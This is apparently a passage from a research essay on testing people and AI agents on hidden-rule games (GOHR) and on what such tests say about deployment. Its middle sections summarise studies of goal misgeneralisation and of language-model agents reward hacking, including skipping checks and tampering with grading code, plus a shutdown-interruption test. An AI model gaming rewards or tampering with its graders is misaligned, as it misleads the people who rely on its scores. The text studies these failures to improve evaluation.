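A learner counts as having mastered a rule after three consecutive boards with no more than two refusals in total, and mastery is dated to the start of the first such run. Someone guessing on a looser rule has about a 1 in 310,000 chance of passing on any given three consecutive boards, and less than a 0.2% chance of passing at any point in 500 boards. The chance is far smaller on a base rule. A person who knows the rule but slips on 5% of moves passes at the first try 86% of the time, compared with 60% if the test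 were ten correct moves in a row.

**Analysis.** The main analysis is a survival model of the logarithm of the number of boards to mastery:

$$\ln T = a_g + b_g\,x + u_{r,g} + v_{r,g}\,x + \varepsilon$$

Here g is the kind of learner, r is the sequence, and x is 0 for the base rule and 1 for the looser one. The terms u and v allow sequences to differ in difficulty and in how much loosening changes it. Loosening the rule multiplies learning time by e^b. The study's single primary test compares b for people with b for the weight-updating agent, and the other comparisons are secondary.

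The size of the study follows from two guesses, which the pilot can improve. Suppose individual learning times vary by a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of two, and the effect of loosening varies between sequences by 0.3. The standard error of the main comparison is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{12} + \frac{2 \times 0.7^2}{12 \times 20} + \frac{2 \times 0.7^2}{12 \times 50}} \approx 0.115$$

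This gives an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of ratios of about 1.4. Learners who never reach mastery provide less information, so the detectable ratio would be somewhat larger in practice.

Another 24 people think aloud as they play, to help explain their moves. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded players of ARC-AGI-3 this way and matched what they said to their moves and the feedback. In the GOHR, the recordings would show whether a player on a looser rule is pursuing a wrong idea or has lost count. Talking may change how people play, so the main analysis excludes these 24.

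Suppose people take 4 boards on the base rules and 6 on the looser ones, while the agent takes 60 on the base rules and 40 on the looser ones. The ratio of looser to base is 1.5 for people and 0.67 for the agent, so the ratio of ratios is 2.25, with a 95% interval of about 1.75 to 2.9. That would confirm the reversal for sequences of this kind. If people with a log took no longer on the looser rules than on the base rules, the slowdown would come from the limits of memory. If they still took 50% longer, the shortage of informative refusals would be the more likely cause.

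## What a comparison can say about deployment

Suppose the study outlined above confirmed that looser sequences slow people down and speed agents up. An engineer who has to find out why a generator keeps failing, one of the problems Bier and colleagues had in mind, might then give the job to an agent. The agent learned this kind of rule more easily than people did, the engineer might reason, so it will do better on the generator. That argument needs four premises:

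1. The test has the same structure as the job.
2. A learner that masters the test has learned the intended rule.
3. An error costs about the same whoever makes it and whenever it happens.
4. Conditions on the job will stay as they were in the test.

### Whether the job resembles the test

Pulick and colleagues wanted decision-makers to be able to relate benchmark results to the features of their own problems. In the GOHR, feedback is immediate and always accurate, a refused move changes nothing on the board, and the player can try again at once. Someone repairing a generator, by contrast, may wait a week to learn whether a repair worked. The generator may also stop failing for an unrelated reason, and a wrong repair may damage it.

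Changing one such feature can determine whether a learner succeeds. Chen and colleagues' participants stayed near chance on the XOR rule when the alien followed it only 80% of the time, although people can learn such combinations from reliable feedback.

Small software changes also matter for agents. Mathew and colleagues' agents lost their record of past boards, which they needed for several rules, because the team had rewritten the GOHR to fit a standard programming interface. An engineer who connects an agent to a plant's control system makes many changes of this size. One way to check the premise is to rerun the comparison on old generator faults whose causes are known.

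### Error-free play under the wrong rule

A player with a sufficient policy may still wrongly believe that red pieces can go only into bucket 0, when bucket 1 also accepts them. If bucket 0 goes out of service, someone who knows the rule will switch to bucket 1, while this player will think that red pieces can no longer be moved.

A policy can also look sufficient because the boards vary too little. If every star so far has been red, every square blue, every triangle black and every circle yellow, then "stars go in the top left" and "red pieces go in the top left" allow the same moves. An agent could clear a million such boards without an error under either rule, but the two rules would allow different moves for a blue star.

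Ruling out guessing does not show which rule a test-taker has learned. Mathew and colleagues (2025) note that each correct answer to a puzzle with three options triples the odds that the test-taker understands the rule rather than guessing. Ten correct answers multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but they don't change the odds between the intended rule and another rule that gives the same ten answers.

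### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

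Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. This can be more dangerous than a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, because a capable agent can do more damage than a clumsy one.

A score alone may not show whether an agent has learned the intended rule. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin was moved. A program that ignored the coin and moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path.

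More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to collect them wherever they appeared. But some tasks need more variation than this. An agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

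*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that standard training can produce the wrong goal if situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. Standard training maximises average reward. If the coin is away from the right-hand end in only one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so training may never correct this behaviour. The paper also proves that training can avoid this weakness by minimising the agent's largest regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible result in a situation and the agent's own. Missing the coin then counts in full, however rare such levels are, provided that training can produce them.

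It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour in mazes with coloured crosses, rings and other objects.

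Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek either a single object or, in two stages, one object and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. An engineer who tests an agent only on its latest task could therefore miss a goal left over from earlier training.

### Language models that earn the reward and miss the task

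*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied a related failure, in which the reward is an imperfect measure of what the designer wants. Çağatan and Zhao turned a set of small grid puzzles into text. In some puzzles, the agent receives a reward while the researchers keep a separate, hidden score for the intended behaviour.

Researchers trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on a visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering the intended one. Prompts to explore, a bonus for varied moves and more precise credit for individual actions did not solve the problem.

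Larger models showed similar behaviour without training on the puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent is meant to complete laps of a circuit marked with arrows. GPT-5-mini instead stepped on and off a single arrow. This is weaker evidence of reward hacking, because the prompt did not state the goal and the loop was not a good way to earn the visible reward. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.07.

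Qwen3-235B-Thinking also got a hidden score of 41.27, about the maximum, on a puzzle that tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off. But its reasoning showed that it walked into the interruption tile because it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model accepts interruption.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with tools, where they could exploit shortcuts such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that grades them. In a comparison involving DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the exploit rate was 13.9% with reinforcement learning after pretraining and 0.6% without it. Simple changes to the environment removed 87.7% of exploits without lowering success on the tasks. However, models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took more on harder versions.

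### How much a clean record proves

Even if conditions never change, a short clean record leaves room for many errors. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Error-free trials | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
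|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

If a system makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n when n is large. Getting that limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no errors, or about 4,740 with one error. Even 0.1% may be too high, since a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day at that rate would average ten errors a day.

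A streak of ten in the GOHR is even weaker evidence of a low error rate than the first row suggests, because the player has many chances to produce one. A player whose error rate stays at 26% will make ten correct moves in a row after 74 moves on average, or about six nine-piece boards. Pulick and colleagues chose the streak because it is good evidence against guessing.

The trials also have to be independent. If an agent's mistakes come from particular layouts, nine moves on one board are not nine separate tests. DQN counted as converged if it made at most three errors in its last 150 boards. With three errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6% per move if every move is independent. If only the boards are independent, and the three errors fell on different boards, up to about 5% of boards could contain an error.

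### When the conditions change

The limit applies only to cases that arise in the same way as the test cases. An agent could complete 3,000 CoinRun levels without missing a coin at the right-hand end, then miss about 40% of coins when they are placed elsewhere.

Suppose 5% of cases in deployment are of a kind the test never included, and the agent fails all of them. Even if its error rate on familiar cases is only 0.1%, its overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. The GOHR agents given pieces in unfamiliar cells had a similar problem, and their error rates roughly doubled under most rules.

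Random testing is an inefficient way to find rare cases that distinguish the right rule from a wrong one. If one case in 10,000 does so, 3,000 random trials have only a 26% chance of including one. A tester who suspects that the agent has learned colour instead of shape can put a blue star on the next board. This works only for wrong rules that somebody has thought of, so the engineer also needs to watch for errors after deployment. Retraining the agent restarts the count of trials, because the earlier results came from a different policy.

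### Errors while learning and errors afterwards

The GOHR charges one point for every refused move. On a real job, a wrong repair may cost far more than an unnecessary inspection, and an early mistake may cost more or less than a late one. If E is the number of errors during learning, p the error rate afterwards and N the number of later decisions, the expected cost is

$$C = c_{\text{learn}}\,E + c_{\text{later}}\,p\,N$$

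where the two c terms are the average costs of an error in each period.

Suppose a person makes 10 errors while learning a rule and then slips on 5% of moves, which adds about 0.47 errors per nine-piece board. Suppose also that an agent makes 305 errors, the total in Pulick and colleagues' example run of DQN, all of them early, and none afterwards. If every error does equal harm, the person does less total harm over about the first 620 boards, and the agent does less beyond that. If the agent can make its 305 errors in a simulator, where they do almost no harm, its total is lower from the first real board.

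Learning should happen in simulation when real errors are expensive or irreversible and the simulator follows the same rule as the real task. Such a simulator is hard to build when the rule is hidden, because nobody can program a rule they don't know. For example, a simulator that models a generator from known physics may leave out the fault the engineer is looking for.

Records of past repairs can help, but they contain only the repairs that someone tried. If every technician has put red pieces in bucket 0, the records won't show that bucket 1 also works. An agent can still learn how to search by practicing on many invented faults in a simulator, as in meta-training. It can then look for the fault in the real generator, with a person approving any step that could do lasting damage.

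### Pairing people with agents

Because different rules were hard for people and for algorithms, Pulick and colleagues suggest pairing them to use both their strengths. The simplest way is to give each problem to the learner that is better at that kind of rule. But whoever assigns the problems would have to know the kind of rule before either learner has found it. Knowledge of the field may provide a clue. Otherwise, both learners could work on the problem separately until one meets a strict standard, though this would mean paying for both.

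People and agents could also work together on the same problem. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When people were stronger than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was stronger, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

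One study in the review shows both patterns with the same interface and AI accuracy. The last column below gives the share of cases in which at least one partner would be right if their errors were unrelated.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

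In both tasks, a person and an AI together could have done better than the better of the two alone, but only the people classifying birds achieved much of that gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

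These experiments predate current models. If the pattern still holds, a person who makes the final decision may now lower the score in hidden-rule games where the best agents outperform most people. A pair also gains little if both partners fail on the same items, an overlap that error consistency can measure.

People may need practice with an AI before they know when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments, which came from 74 papers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants found out whether answers were correct, and a typical study had 30 trials and no practice. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no such feedback, the human–AI combination performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner. With both explanations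 and feedback, it performed 0.30 better, although the interval includes zero. No study varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the result.

The GOHR would suit an experiment on this question. Players get feedback on every move, but they do not find out whether an AI suggestion they ignored was right. An experimenter could reveal this to half the players and see whether those players are quicker to learn when to follow the AI.

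Suggesting the best action for a task can leave people worse off than giving them no help, as Dieckow and Murena show in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. For example, a chess program might suggest a sacrifice that wins only if the player finds the next five moves. A useful assistant therefore has to account for what its user will do next.

Researchers have begun to study such help in the GOHR. *Benefits of co-learning with an AI agent*, a 2026 preprint by Jacob Feldman and colleagues, is the source of the two-player games in which Mathew and colleagues tried to identify assisted players. These games can show how people use an adviser that improves, but they cannot show that an agent's strengths make up for people's weaknesses, because the adviser's accuracy follows a fixed schedule and doesn't depend on what it has learned about the rule.

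An agent that started from random weights would make a poor partner for a beginner, because it learns simple rules more slowly than people do and its early suggestions would be little better than guesses. A language model, though, could learn fast enough to help.

### Metrics for AI assurance

In engineering, assurance means evidence that a system will meet its requirements in a stated use. The Rutgers project that Gallos presents, *Objective Metrics for AI Assurance*, aims to develop such evidence by testing people and AI on the same hidden rules. In one of the planned competitions, a person with AI help competes against a person without it. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded part of the group's work on the game.

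Mathew and colleagues (2025) argue for a new kind of measurement. They compare today's AI to early steam engines, which people built long before thermodynamics explained their limits. They also use an example from the physicist Lord Kelvin, in which diamond cuts ruby and ruby cuts quartz. This ranks the three by hardness but doesn't show how much harder one is than another.

One research team proposes measuring a hidden rule's difficulty by counting the examples a typical person needs before making errors on only 5% or 10% of similar problems. Rules measured this way could serve as fixed reference points for placing both people and machines on a scale. The team expects difficulty to have several dimensions, so a single scale would not be enough.

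The measurements would need longer sessions than those in the 2022 experiment. By the formula above, showing that one player's error rate is below 5% takes 59 error-free moves after the player has learned the rule, or nearly seven nine-piece boards.

The reference points would also have to be stable, and for agents they are not, since switching from cell maps to object lists reversed the order of the quadrant and shape rules. Reference values from people might be stable, but an agent's position relative to them would still depend on its encoding. Assurance would therefore have to cover the complete system the engineer plans to install, including its encoding.

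The project has not yet shown that mastery of hidden rules predicts performance on a real job. A direct test could rank 20 agents by how quickly they master a set of GOHR rules and by how many faults they diagnose correctly on real generators. With that many agents, the correlation between the two rankings would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even a strong correlation would support using the GOHR only to choose agents for diagnosing generator faults. Using it to choose agents for identifying a fraudster's methods would need a separate test.
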